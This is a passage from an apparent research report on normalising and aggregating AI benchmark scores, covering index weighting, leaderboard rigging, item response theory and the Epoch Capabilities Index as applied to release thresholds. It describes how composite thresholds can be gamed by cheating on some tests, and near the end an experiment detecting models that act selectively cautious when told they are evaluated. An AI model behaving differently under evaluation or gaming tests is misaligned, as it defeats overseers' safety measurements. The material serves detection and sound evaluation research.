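*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks benchmarks instead of models. The paper draws on scores on 158 benchmarks, collected from the technical reports of 117 models. Each benchmark's rating depends on how well it separates the models, how much room for improvement it leaves and how many capable models report a score on it.

Such an index needs some arbitrary settings. For example, Zhu and colleagues ignore gaps between two models smaller than 2% of the observed range. Thresholds from 0.5% to 5% gave rankings that correlated at least 0.958 with the original and kept nine or ten of its top ten benchmarks. They also measure spread using the middle 80% of scores, and five other measures of spread all gave correlations of at least 0.992.

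Tests without a maximum score need another constant. Zhu and colleagues place 100 at 1.25 times the best score anyone has reported, so the current record always becomes 80. The constant determines how much room for improvement the test seems to have, which is 20 points with 1.25 and 9 points with 1.1. It can't change the order of the models on that test, nor can it change the share of gaps that are large enough to count, because the gaps and the range shrink in proportion.

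A new record also lowers every older normalised score. Suppose the record on GDPval-AA, the test of professional office work, is Mythos 5.1's 1853, which is normalised to 80. If a later model scores 2000, Mythos 5.1 drops to 74. This hardly matters for an index of benchmarks, but the same drop would move a model from above a release limit of 75 to below it.

In the same data, the exchange rates between real tests can be large. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the models average about 92% (weighted by capability) and the middle 80% of them span 13.7 points. On the telecoms part of Tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the middle 80% span 64.2 points. Dividing each score by this spread would make one point on GSM8K, which is nearly solved, count as much as 4.7 points on the Tau2-bench test.

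One erratic model can also set the min-max scale. In a *TML-Bench* competition to forecast foot traffic, the best agent had a median error of 0.065 with the longest time allowance. Another had a median error of 0.108, but the middle half of its runs ranged from 0.070 to 0.222. If that agent was the worst in the group, luck in its five runs determined how much the other agents' errors counted. In a different competition, many agents' errors were within a few ten-thousandths of one another, yet min-max normalisation gave the best agent a 1 and the worst a 0.

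Fixed references avoid this. The company Reflection used them while developing Beam, a model that anyone can download. For each evaluation, the *Beam Model Technical Report* defines the normalised score as

z = (s − f) / (h − f)

where s is the raw score, f is the score of a model that Beam should at least match and h is the score of a stronger model that serves as the target. (This z is a min-max score with chosen anchors, and has nothing to do with standard deviations.) Reflection averaged these scores within categories such as safety and instruction-following, and then averaged the categories. An evaluation in a category of two therefore counts five times as much as one in a category of ten.

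Reflection moved the upper reference as stronger models appeared, hence the warning mentioned earlier about comparing scores across different references. An invented example shows how much can change. Suppose the references are 40 and 60 for instruction-following and 80 and 90 for safety:

| Model | Instruction-following | Safety | Average, upper safety reference 90 | Average, upper safety reference 100 |
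|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 55 | 84 | 0.575 | 0.475 |
| Y | 50 | 87 | 0.600 | 0.425 |

Y leads until Reflection adopts a target model with a perfect safety score. This widens the safety range, which halves the value of each safety point and puts X ahead. Raising the safety target therefore reduces the weight of safety in the overall score, which is probably the opposite of what the developer intended. Reflection used the overall score as an internal summary and a target for improvement, and occasional changes of scale are more tolerable for those uses than for a release threshold.

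### Chance in a composite score

A composite score contains sampling error from every test in it. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimate this error by *bootstrapping*. They draw questions at random from each test, allowing repeats, until they have as many as the test has, and then recalculate the composite score. They repeat this many times. The spread of the resulting scores shows how much the composite score depends on which questions happened to be in the tests.

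In one of their simulations, two models take tests of 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Both score 50% on the two large tests. On the small one, model A scores 50% and model B scores 57.5%, so B leads by 2.5 points on a plain average of the three tests. The 95% interval for B's lead runs from about −1 to +6 points, which includes zero. About 97% of the uncertainty comes from the 200-question test, because the plain average gives it the same weight as tests 50 and 100 times as large.

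The researchers also tried a Bayesian model, which combines the results with prior beliefs about each AI model. It gave an interval of 0.3 to 2.1 points and correctly identified B as better. However, the prior beliefs they chose already favoured B, which weakens this result as evidence for the method. A developer with a prior belief that its new model is safe could get a similarly reassuring answer.

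Bootstrapping can also supply the constants for min-max normalisation. Longjohn and colleagues use the highest and lowest scores on a test across all the bootstrap samples, instead of the highest and lowest scores that the models actually got. Although they don't discuss it, this also keeps a saturated test from dominating the composite score when its differences could easily be chance. In the earlier example, three models refuse 99.1%, 99.3% and 99.5% of 1,000 harmful requests, and ordinary min-max normalisation gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. In 1,000 bootstrap samples, chance alone would produce scores from roughly 98% to 100%, so the models would get about 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75. The range is about five times as wide, so each percentage point on the test counts about a fifth as much towards the composite score.

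When two models take the same tests, the uncertainty in the gap between them is usually smaller than their separate intervals suggest, because an unusually hard question tends to lower both scores. If their composite scores have similar variances and a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the gap is about 70% of what it would be if the scores were independent. Longjohn and colleagues therefore recommend calculating an interval for the difference itself. Reflection did this for Beam with 10,000 bootstrap samples, keeping the two models' results on each task together. According to its report, these intervals leave out differences between training runs, systematic marking errors and any uncertainty in the references.

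That last omission matters most for a release threshold. A model might score 0.78 with an interval of 0.76 to 0.80, entirely above a limit of 0.75. But that interval is valid only if the scale is correct, and a different reasonable pair of references could shift the score by more than 0.03, enough to put it below the limit.

### Win rates, mean scores and leaderboard rigging

Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* is a widely used framework for testing language models and has been in maintenance mode since June 2026. Its leaderboards originally ranked models by *mean win rate*, the share of the other models that a model beats on each test, averaged over the tests. Win rates don't need a common unit, so they can be averaged across HELM's tests, which use different metrics.

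In 2025, the HELM Capabilities leaderboard switched from the win rate to the mean score. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) says this was because a model's win rate depends on which other models are on the list and can change a lot when scores change slightly. If twenty models are within one point of one another on a test, half a point can move a model from the middle to the top. The same half point raises a mean of ten tests by only 0.05.

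The mean score also has a problem, because good results on some tests can make up for bad results on others. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) reports the mean of seven benchmarks. One tests safety, while others test grammar and school subjects, so a model can make up for unsafe answers with good grammar. This does little harm on a leaderboard of language ability, but it would make no sense in a release rule.

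Gordienko and colleagues asked how easily a developer could cheat under different rules. They assumed that training a model on the questions from some of the tests would give it perfect scores on those tests and leave its other scores unchanged. For each model, they calculated the smallest number of tests the developer would have to cheat on to move it to the top of the leaderboard. They used 22 models' scores on the 57 subjects of MMLU and 4,507 models' scores on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. The table gives the result for the median model.

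| Rule | MMLU subjects needed, out of 57 | BIG-Bench Hard tasks needed, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority of tests against each rival | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The mean score was the easiest aggregate to rig on MMLU, and close to the easiest on BIG-Bench Hard. A perfect score obtained by cheating usually beats the leader's score by a wide margin, and averaging lets that surplus make up for tests on which the model is still behind. A win rate counts a narrow win as much as an overwhelming one, so the developer has to cheat on nearly every test. The comparison did not include composites of min-max scores or z-scores, but these are also sums and allow the same compensation.

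These assumptions make cheating look more effective than it usually is, since leaked questions rarely produce perfect scores. But passing a release threshold can take less cheating than reaching first place. Suppose a model averages 0.70 on ten tests and the threshold is 0.75. Raising one score from 0.5 to 1 lifts the average to the threshold, even if the model still fails the weapons test. Under separate limits, the developer would have to cheat on every test that the model fails. There might be only one of those, but raising the score on a different test would not help.

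A win rate would nevertheless make a poor release threshold, because a model's rivals may all be unsafe.

### Eight models on AIR-Bench

AIR-Bench tests how reliably models decline risky requests. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, published AIR-Bench scores for eight models in four risk categories. Scores range from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

| Model | System and operational | Content safety | Societal | Legal and rights |
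|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Grok-4 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

The next table combines the four categories in different ways. The raw averages are as published. The author calculated the other columns, using the eight models as the reference set and weighting the categories equally after normalisation.

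| Model | Raw average | Min-max | Z-score | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.55 | 0.29 | −0.67 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.48 | 0.15 | −1.07 | 0.11 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.01 | −1.46 | 0.07 |

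Raw averages, min-max and z-scores put all eight models in the same order. So does tanh normalisation, although all its scores lie between 0.49 and 0.51. Only the mean win rate differs, by putting Claude ahead of GPT-5. GPT-5 leads by a lot in one category and Claude by a little in two, and a win rate ignores the size of a lead. HELM's change of rule would therefore have decided which model came first here. (The two tie at 0.95 in the last category. If the unrounded scores favoured GPT-5, their win rates would be equal.)

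If the release threshold is 0.75, Qwen3 passes with a raw average of 0.79 but fails with a min-max average of 0.74, although it ranks third by both methods. With tanh normalisation, all eight models fail. Raw and min-max averages give different verdicts on at least one model for almost four fifths of the possible thresholds between 0 and 1, even though they rank the eight models in the same order (rank correlation of 1).

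Using the same threshold on two different scales may seem unfair. On a single test, the developer could convert the threshold along with the scores, and every verdict would stay the same. A model scoring 0.75 in every category would have a min-max average of 0.637. If the threshold is 0.637, Qwen3 passes, Gemini fails with 0.624, and all the verdicts match those from the raw averages.

But a composite score has no single correct conversion. A model with 0.85 in content safety, 0.65 in system and operational risks, and 0.75 in the others also has a raw average of 0.75, but its min-max average is 0.669. If we swap the 0.85 and the 0.65, the min-max average is 0.605. Gemini's 0.624 is between the two, so whether it passes depends on which model the developer uses to convert the threshold.

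A model's min-max average also depends on which other models are in the reference set. If we leave out the three weakest models, Qwen3's min-max average falls from 0.74 to 0.45. If we keep all eight and add a hypothetical ninth that scores 0 in every category, Qwen3's average rises to 0.84. Qwen3's answers are the same in all three cases, and its raw average stays at 0.79.

Leaving out the three weakest models changes the leader. Claude then scores 0.901 and GPT-5 scores 0.897, and Claude also ranks first by z-score. The 0.004 gap is too small to trust because the published scores have only two decimal places, but the change of leader shows that the stable order depended partly on including the three weak models.

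Qwen3's raw average also hides its low system and operational score of 0.61, because its three better scores compensate for it. If the developer required at least 0.75 in every category, only GPT-5 and Claude would pass, and no model's result would depend on which others were in the table.

### When the order is stable

The order of the eight models is stable mainly because, in 23 of the 28 pairs, one model is better in all four categories, or better in three and tied in the fourth, so no positive weights can reverse their order. The other five pairs are GPT-5 and Claude, Qwen3 and Gemini, Gemini and Llama, Grok and GLM, and Grok and DeepSeek.

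Pairs like these are common when tests are closely related. Correlations between the four AIR-Bench categories range from 0.89 to 0.99, so a model that does well in one tends to do well in the others. The categories also share a unit and have fairly similar ranges, so normalisation doesn't change their relative weights much. The largest change makes a point of content safety worth 1.9 points of system and operational risk.

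For the five undecided pairs, we can calculate how much the weights would have to change to reverse the order. GPT-5 leads Claude by 0.17 in the system category, while Claude leads by 0.05 in content safety and 0.02 in societal risks. If the other categories kept equal weights, Claude would come out ahead only if content safety counted for more than three times as much as each of them. By coincidence, Llama would overtake Gemini at the same point. A developer who thinks content safety is four times as important will therefore get a different order from one who weights the categories equally, although both calculations are correct.

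Rankings from a more typical set of release tests would be less stable, partly because some of the tests, such as those for harmful and benign requests, tend to favour different models. The tests also have different units, so each normalisation method can change the weights more. New models from the leading developers often have similar scores, so a small change in weights is enough to change the order of two of them.

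Normalised scores are even harder to compare when results are missing, which happens because developers don't all run the same tests. *AIR-Bench* scores are available for all eight models here, but *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) had to compare languages that appeared in different datasets. It warns that z-scores may penalise languages that appear only in the harder datasets, and that min-max normalisation can exaggerate small differences when a dataset covers few languages. Similarly, if only the three most careful developers run a safety test, a fairly safe model from one of them would get a poor z-score, which its developer could have avoided by skipping the test.

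### What a high rank correlation hides

A rank correlation covers every model in the table, and most of them are far from the threshold. Any sensible method will put GPT-5 above Grok-4, and such easy cases keep the correlation high even if the method reorders the models in the middle.

*ABAQUS* (2026), an index of the resources available for different languages, shows how large this effect can be. The researchers changed the weights of its components at random 1,000 times. Across all 4,559 languages, the average correlation with the original ranking was 0.989. But among the 518 languages that originally scored between 10 and 20, it was 0.866, and a typical language's rank varied over 244 places even after excluding the most extreme tenth of the draws. When the researchers gave every component equal weight, the correlation within this group fell to 0.220. With a pass threshold of 15, the overall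 correlation of 0.989 would have been almost useless for predicting which of these languages would pass.

A rank correlation also depends only on the order of the scores. If we halved every score in the AIR-Bench table, the rank correlation with the original would still be 1, but no model would pass a threshold of 0.75.

The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which ranks countries, has a more useful check. It recalculates its scores with seven normalisation methods, combined with other choices such as how to average the indicators, and compares each pair of countries separately. If one country is ahead of another in every version, their order doesn't depend on the choice of method. A developer could do the same for a new model and its predecessor, and could also count how many versions put the new model above the release threshold. However, the developer would need to convert the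 threshold for each version, and the AIR-Bench example shows that there is more than one way to do this.

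## Capability indices fitted by a statistical model

Min-max and z-score normalisation work badly when developers haven't all run the same tests. Exam boards have a similar problem when students sit different papers, because the marks don't show who is more able if one paper may have been harder. *Item response theory* deals with this by estimating every student's ability and every question's difficulty together from all the answers. Epoch AI adapted the method to AI models and benchmarks when it built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

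### Capability, difficulty and slope

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind the index:

expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

In this formula, C is an AI model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty in the same units, and α is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases from there.

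Epoch AI's example uses two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. Multiplying 4.6 by the slopes gives 0.368 for WeirdML and 0.966 for ARC-AGI, and applying σ to these values gives expected scores of 59% and 72%.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
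|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Capability points between scores of 20% and 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The steeper benchmark better separates models near its difficulty, but it saturates sooner. At a capability of 170, the formula gives 99% on ARC-AGI and 88% on WeirdML.

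Epoch AI starts with only the scores and searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together reproduce them most closely. This works only if enough models have taken the same benchmarks. Suppose model P scores 50% on an easy test and model R scores 50% on a hard one, and neither has taken the other's test. Model Q scores 80% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one. If both slopes are 0.1, Q is 13.9 points above the easy test's difficulty and 13.9 points below the hard test's. The hard test is therefore 27.7 points harder, and R is 27.7 points more capable than P, although their raw scores are identical. Any error in Q's results would distort this comparison because Q is the only link between P and R, so a reliable index needs many such links.

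The scores can't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all while halving the slopes, leaves the expected scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixes both the zero point and the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

### The tanh curve in reverse

The logistic function is the hyperbolic tangent in another form:

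σ(x) = ½(1 + tanh(x/2))

Tanh normalisation, ½(tanh(0.01z) + 1), is the same as the logistic function σ(0.02z). This follows from the identity tanh(x/2) = (1 − e^(−x)) / (1 + e^(−x)). Adding 1 to both sides and halving gives ½(tanh(x/2) + 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which is σ(x), and here x = 0.02z.

However, the two methods use the curve in opposite directions. In tanh normalisation, a score goes in and a normalised score comes out. In the ECI, a capability goes in and an expected score comes out. To estimate capability from a score s on a single test, we have to run the curve backwards:

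C = D + (1/α) ln(s / (1 − s))

A fitted capability index stretches extreme scores instead of compressing them. On WeirdML, improving from 50% to 60% corresponds to 5 points of capability, but improving from 85% to 95% corresponds to 15 because it removes two thirds of the failures.

Counting failures instead of successes also no longer changes the size of the gap between two models, because swapping s for 1 − s only changes the sign of the logarithm. For example, the harmless response rates of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 differ by 0.39 on this logarithmic scale, and so do their failure rates.

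Stretching would be risky if every result counted equally, because one lucky answer near the ceiling would look like a big jump in capability. But results near the ceiling have little influence on the estimate. When a model either passes or fails a question, the information that the question provides about its ability is

α²p(1 − p)

where p is the model's chance of passing. A question with a 99% chance of a pass provides only 4% as much information as one with the same slope and a 50% chance. Min-max normalisation does the reverse, since it can give a saturated test the largest weight per point.

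Points on one test can still be traded for points on another, but the rate now depends on the slopes. Suppose a model scores about 50% on both WeirdML and ARC-AGI, and the two are equally noisy. In a least-squares fit, one more percentage point on ARC-AGI raises the model's estimated capability 2.6 times as much as one more point on WeirdML, which is the ratio of the slopes. A benchmark gets a steep slope when its scores rise in step with the scores on other benchmarks. This is sensible for measuring an ability that all the tests share, but much less so for safety, because a test that detects a separate danger will agree poorly with the others and so get a shallow slope and little influence.

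### How well the first version fitted

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores in a complete table. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

The researchers checked the fit with R², the share of the variation in scores that the formula accounts for. It averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. They calculated R² on the same scores they had used to fit the formula, so it doesn't show how well the formula would predict a new model's results.

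A better test compares the index with a measure outside it. Ho and colleagues took the models whose time horizons METR had measured and fitted a straight line to about 60% of them, predicting the logarithm of the horizon from the capability score. On the remaining models, R² was 0.85. Predicting from GPQA Diamond alone, a set of graduate-level science questions, gave 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath did better than the index, at 0.97, but with data from only about ten models.

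This is good evidence that the index measures something real. However, the models come from several generations, and almost any two measures that improve over time will correlate across generations. A release decision often depends on comparing models from the same few months, and an R² of 0.85 across generations is little evidence that the index compares those models accurately.

Some results also depend on choices unrelated to the models. The fit uses each benchmark's average score, so splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would double its weight. Ho and colleagues say the fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

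The researchers also used the index to test whether AI progress had accelerated. They fitted two straight lines to the capabilities of the leading models, with a bend between them, and compared the slopes. In simulated data with moderate noise, they could detect a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But when the simulated pace stayed the same, they still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. In the real data, the best-fitting bend was in April 2024, when the rise in capability went from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, 1.95 times as fast.

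Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* later tested four measures for an acceleration. It found strong evidence of one in the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, but not in the second version of WeirdML. Reasoning models appear to be the cause. The agreement among the first three measures is reassuring, although the ECI includes several mathematics benchmarks and so isn't independent of the mathematics index.

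### The 2026 version

In November 2026, Epoch AI began estimating the index with a Bayesian model (Álvarez and Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). This model starts with a wide range of possible values for each capability, difficulty and slope, and uses the scores to calculate how probable each value is. Epoch AI reports the mean for each AI model, with an interval that should contain the true value with 90% probability. The current fit covers 59 benchmarks and gives scores for 264 AI models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

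The new version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so a benchmark with erratic results has less influence than an equally steep one with consistent results. If the standard deviation of scores around the curve is 10 percentage points for a model expected to get 50%, the formula reduces it to about 4 points for a model expected to get 95%.

A model gets a score only if at least four of its benchmark results fall between 0.1 and 0.9 after rescaling. This excludes models that the benchmarks provide little information about. But it would also exclude a very capable model that had saturated nearly all the benchmarks, the kind of model a release rule most needs to cover.

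Perfect scores also cause a problem, because the statistical model uses the beta distribution, which can't produce a score of exactly 1. Epoch AI therefore replaces 1 with 0.999. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, points out that this choice affects the results. This is probably because the formula for the beta distribution contains the logarithm of 1 minus the score, which is −6.9 for a score of 0.999 and −9.2 for 0.9999. A perfect score therefore counts as stronger evidence of high capability if Epoch AI replaces it with a number closer to 1. A benchmark with a few hundred questions can't distinguish 0.999 from 0.9999.

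The intervals are useful for release thresholds. In Epoch AI's data on leading models, Gemini 2.5 Pro has an ECI of 144.6 with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3, and o3 has 147.1 with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5. If stronger safeguards were compulsory above 145, o3's whole interval would be over the limit, while Gemini's score would be just under it with much of its interval over. A cautious developer could apply the limit to the top of the interval, but the rule would have to specify this in advance.

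The interval doesn't cover every way a score can change. Epoch AI explains in its *FAQ* that new data may slightly shift the scores of models whose own results haven't changed, and that it may revisit the anchors. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. That is 24 points above GPT-5, whereas the two anchors are only 20 points apart. If new data widened the underlying gap between the anchors by 10% and changed nothing else, Fable 5.2 would fall to 171.8, and a limit of 173 would no longer apply to it.

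A developer could prevent this by freezing the difficulties and slopes and estimating only the new model's capability. When the frozen benchmarks saturated, the developer could add harder ones and link them to the old scale through models tested on both sets.

### Are the steps equal?

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has equal steps of this kind, because each measures something related to capability rather than capability itself.

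The algebra supports Lewis. If we replace every capability C with K = e^C and every difficulty D with L = e^D, the formula σ(α(ln K − ln L)) gives the same expected scores, so it fits the data equally well. But adding 1 to C multiplies K by about 2.7. The benchmark results can't determine which scale has the "real" equal steps. Epoch AI's steps are equal because it chose to write the formula using the difference C − D.

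METR's time horizon is an example of the other choice. The formula given earlier for a model's chance of completing a task of length t can be rearranged as

p(t) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

This is item response theory with ln h as the capability and ln t as the difficulty. METR reports h rather than ln h, so equal steps in capability appear as repeated doublings of h. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon.

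The two methods also estimate difficulty differently. METR times people, which is why its results are in hours, whereas the ECI infers difficulty from AI scores. Fithian's analysis uses both, converting human time into difficulty based on the AI results. Its horizons predicted held-out results better than the standard horizons did, which suggests that human time alone is an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for AI.

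Uneven steps in a scale matter when someone uses the size of the gap between models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses a capability scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores to build a quality-adjusted price index for AI services. The adjusted price fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about half. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of the models (correlation 0.998), but it changed the distances between them. As a result, the yearly price trend changed by 0.49 log points, two thirds of its original size. A release rule based on the pace of progress could be just as sensitive.

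### The versions at Anthropic and METR

Anthropic built its own version of the ECI by copying Epoch AI's code and adding private benchmarks, according to the third-party summary *Epoch AI*. This version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results connect the public and private data, so the scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. For example, Mythos 5.1 scores 161.98 on Anthropic's scale and Fable 5.2 scores 174 on Epoch AI's, so the difference of about 12 doesn't measure the improvement from one to the other.

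To judge whether progress has accelerated, a developer can calculate a *slope ratio*, the yearly gain after a certain date divided by the yearly gain before it. Shifting or stretching the scale doesn't change the ratio, so it doesn't depend on the arbitrary anchors. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated a ratio of 1.9 on Anthropic's index, with October 2025 as the dividing date. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but found no decisive evidence of this.

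The choice of date can greatly change the slope ratio. Suppose the record on an index, measured every six months, is 140, 143, 146, 152, 158 and 164. If we place the change at 146, the record rises by 3 points per half-year before it and 6 afterwards, so the ratio is 2. If we place it at 158, the ratio is 1.33. A rule that required action when the pace doubled would apply only in the first case. Such a rule would therefore need a method for choosing the date and, ideally, a minimum standard of evidence that the change is real, given how often Ho and colleagues' method raised false alarms.

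Outsiders can't easily check these estimates. They don't have the results of Anthropic's private benchmarks, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

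METR also has an index, the MCI. Kinniment and colleagues explain how they model it in an appendix to their November update, next to another appendix on checks of the time horizon. Having both measures should help as the longest tasks run out, provided METR doesn't use the same tasks for each.

### How many abilities the scores measure

The formula represents each AI model's capability as a single number, so two models with the same ECI should get the same score on every benchmark, apart from noise. Ho and colleagues found clear exceptions. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

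These differences follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham's analysis of much the same data, in which two dimensions explained most of the variation in scores. The first was close to general capability. Burnham called the second "Claudiness", meaning strong in coding but weak in vision and mathematics.

One number is still a good summary for most purposes, since it predicts benchmark scores fairly well and agrees with time horizons, but it can mislead release decisions about unusual models. Epoch AI says that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. Suppose ten benchmarks all have a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, and a model scores 50% on nine of them and 99% on the tenth, a virology exam. The virology score alone would imply a capability of 196. A least-squares fit to all ten gives 152 because the nine lower scores compensate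 for the high one, so the model would fall below a release threshold of 160.

Researchers can give each model several capability scores and each question a separate slope for each capability. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, for example, checks benchmarks question by question to find out which capabilities they measure. A version with several capabilities could show that the model above was exceptional at virology. But the developer would then have several scores again, and combining them into one would require deciding how much each counts.

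### Fitting the same formula to safety tests

The ECI measures what models can do. A similar index of how safely they behave would require a general tendency to be safe that affects the results of all the tests. Two groups of researchers looked for such a tendency in 2026.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 models to more than 5,000 questions in eight safety benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark and looked for common factors among the 134 models with complete data. A single factor explained 47% of the variation and fitted badly. Two factors explained 69% and three 77%. They preferred three, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, though they acknowledge the data don't clearly favour three over two.

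The first factor shows why a single safety score would mislead. Ability on HarmBench and ability on SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated at around −0.7 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering benign requests that look harmful. Five of the eight benchmarks test refusal of harmful requests and only one tests over-refusal. A model that refused everything would get about 100% on the five and 0% on the one, an average of 83% across those six. The ECI's current formula couldn't represent this conflict either, because it requires every slope to be positive. If models with more of the general trait do worse on a test, the fit has to treat that test's results mostly as noise.

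Truthfulness and refusal strictness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. No choice of slopes can turn two unrelated traits into one, so a composite score would need a relative weight for false statements and harmful answers, which can't be estimated from the data.

The third factor is less convincing. It consists mainly of AdvBench, which contains harmful requests, and Health-ORSC, which covers health questions. These were the only two of the eight tests that the researchers marked by searching the answers for set phrases, so the factor may partly reflect how often models use those phrases. Do-Not-Answer, another test of refusal, fell in the truthfulness group, which is also hard to explain by its subject. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries, not as proven traits.

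In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked whether even one benchmark measures a single trait. They used results from HELM Safety, in which four sets of questions test how models respond to harmful requests. Three of the sets were saturated, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%, and they analysed 81 models' answers to 398 of its questions.

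The researchers hid a fifth of the answers and tried to predict them. The best version with one ability gave the actual outcomes a typical probability of 72%. A version with three abilities, one each for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text, gave them 77%. The copyright questions account for much of the difference, perhaps because reproducing a text depends on whether a model has memorised it. Without those questions, the version with two abilities predicted better than the version with one in all five trials, but the typical probability only rose from 75% to 76%. HarmBench therefore measures more than one thing, but a single refusal scale for direct and scenario-based requests would lose little predictive accuracy.

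Stewart and colleagues also compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. On 13 questions, the two developers' models had different pass rates even at the same estimated refusal ability. The number fell to one when ability was estimated separately for the three kinds of request. Mixing several kinds of question in one score can therefore make one developer's models look safer than the other's. With so few models, many of them closely related, it would be unwise to treat this as proof that the developers don't differ.

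A developer could use these methods to build separate scales for refusing harmful requests, answering benign ones and truthfulness, and set a limit on each. Fitting these scales would require many models. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and fitted each separately, the 25 steepest questions on AdvBench in one half kept only 28% of their slope in the other. Adding prior assumptions about plausible slopes raised this to 68%. A developer with a dozen models would have to use slopes estimated from other developers' models and hope that they apply to its own.

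Once the slopes and difficulties are known, testers can choose each question to suit the model's estimated ability. This let the researchers estimate scores on several of the benchmarks with about ten questions, a reduction of 97–99%. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to six safety benchmarks. Developers could then test a model repeatedly during training as well as before release, though a short test that reproduces a benchmark's score is no better than the benchmark at predicting how the model will behave in use.

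Item response theory can also flag a model whose average score is normal but whose pattern of answers is very unlikely, such as one that fails easy questions and passes hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, in some cases only on certain questions. At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models, a check for such patterns caught at least 80% of the runs with selective caution. It caught only 35% of those in which the model was more cautious throughout, because such a model looks like one that is simply stricter. Comparing the result with the model's earlier scores caught most of the rest, and the two checks together caught 94–97%. These models were following an instruction, but a model that had learned during training to behave differently when tested might be harder to catch.

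## How published safety frameworks turn scores into decisions

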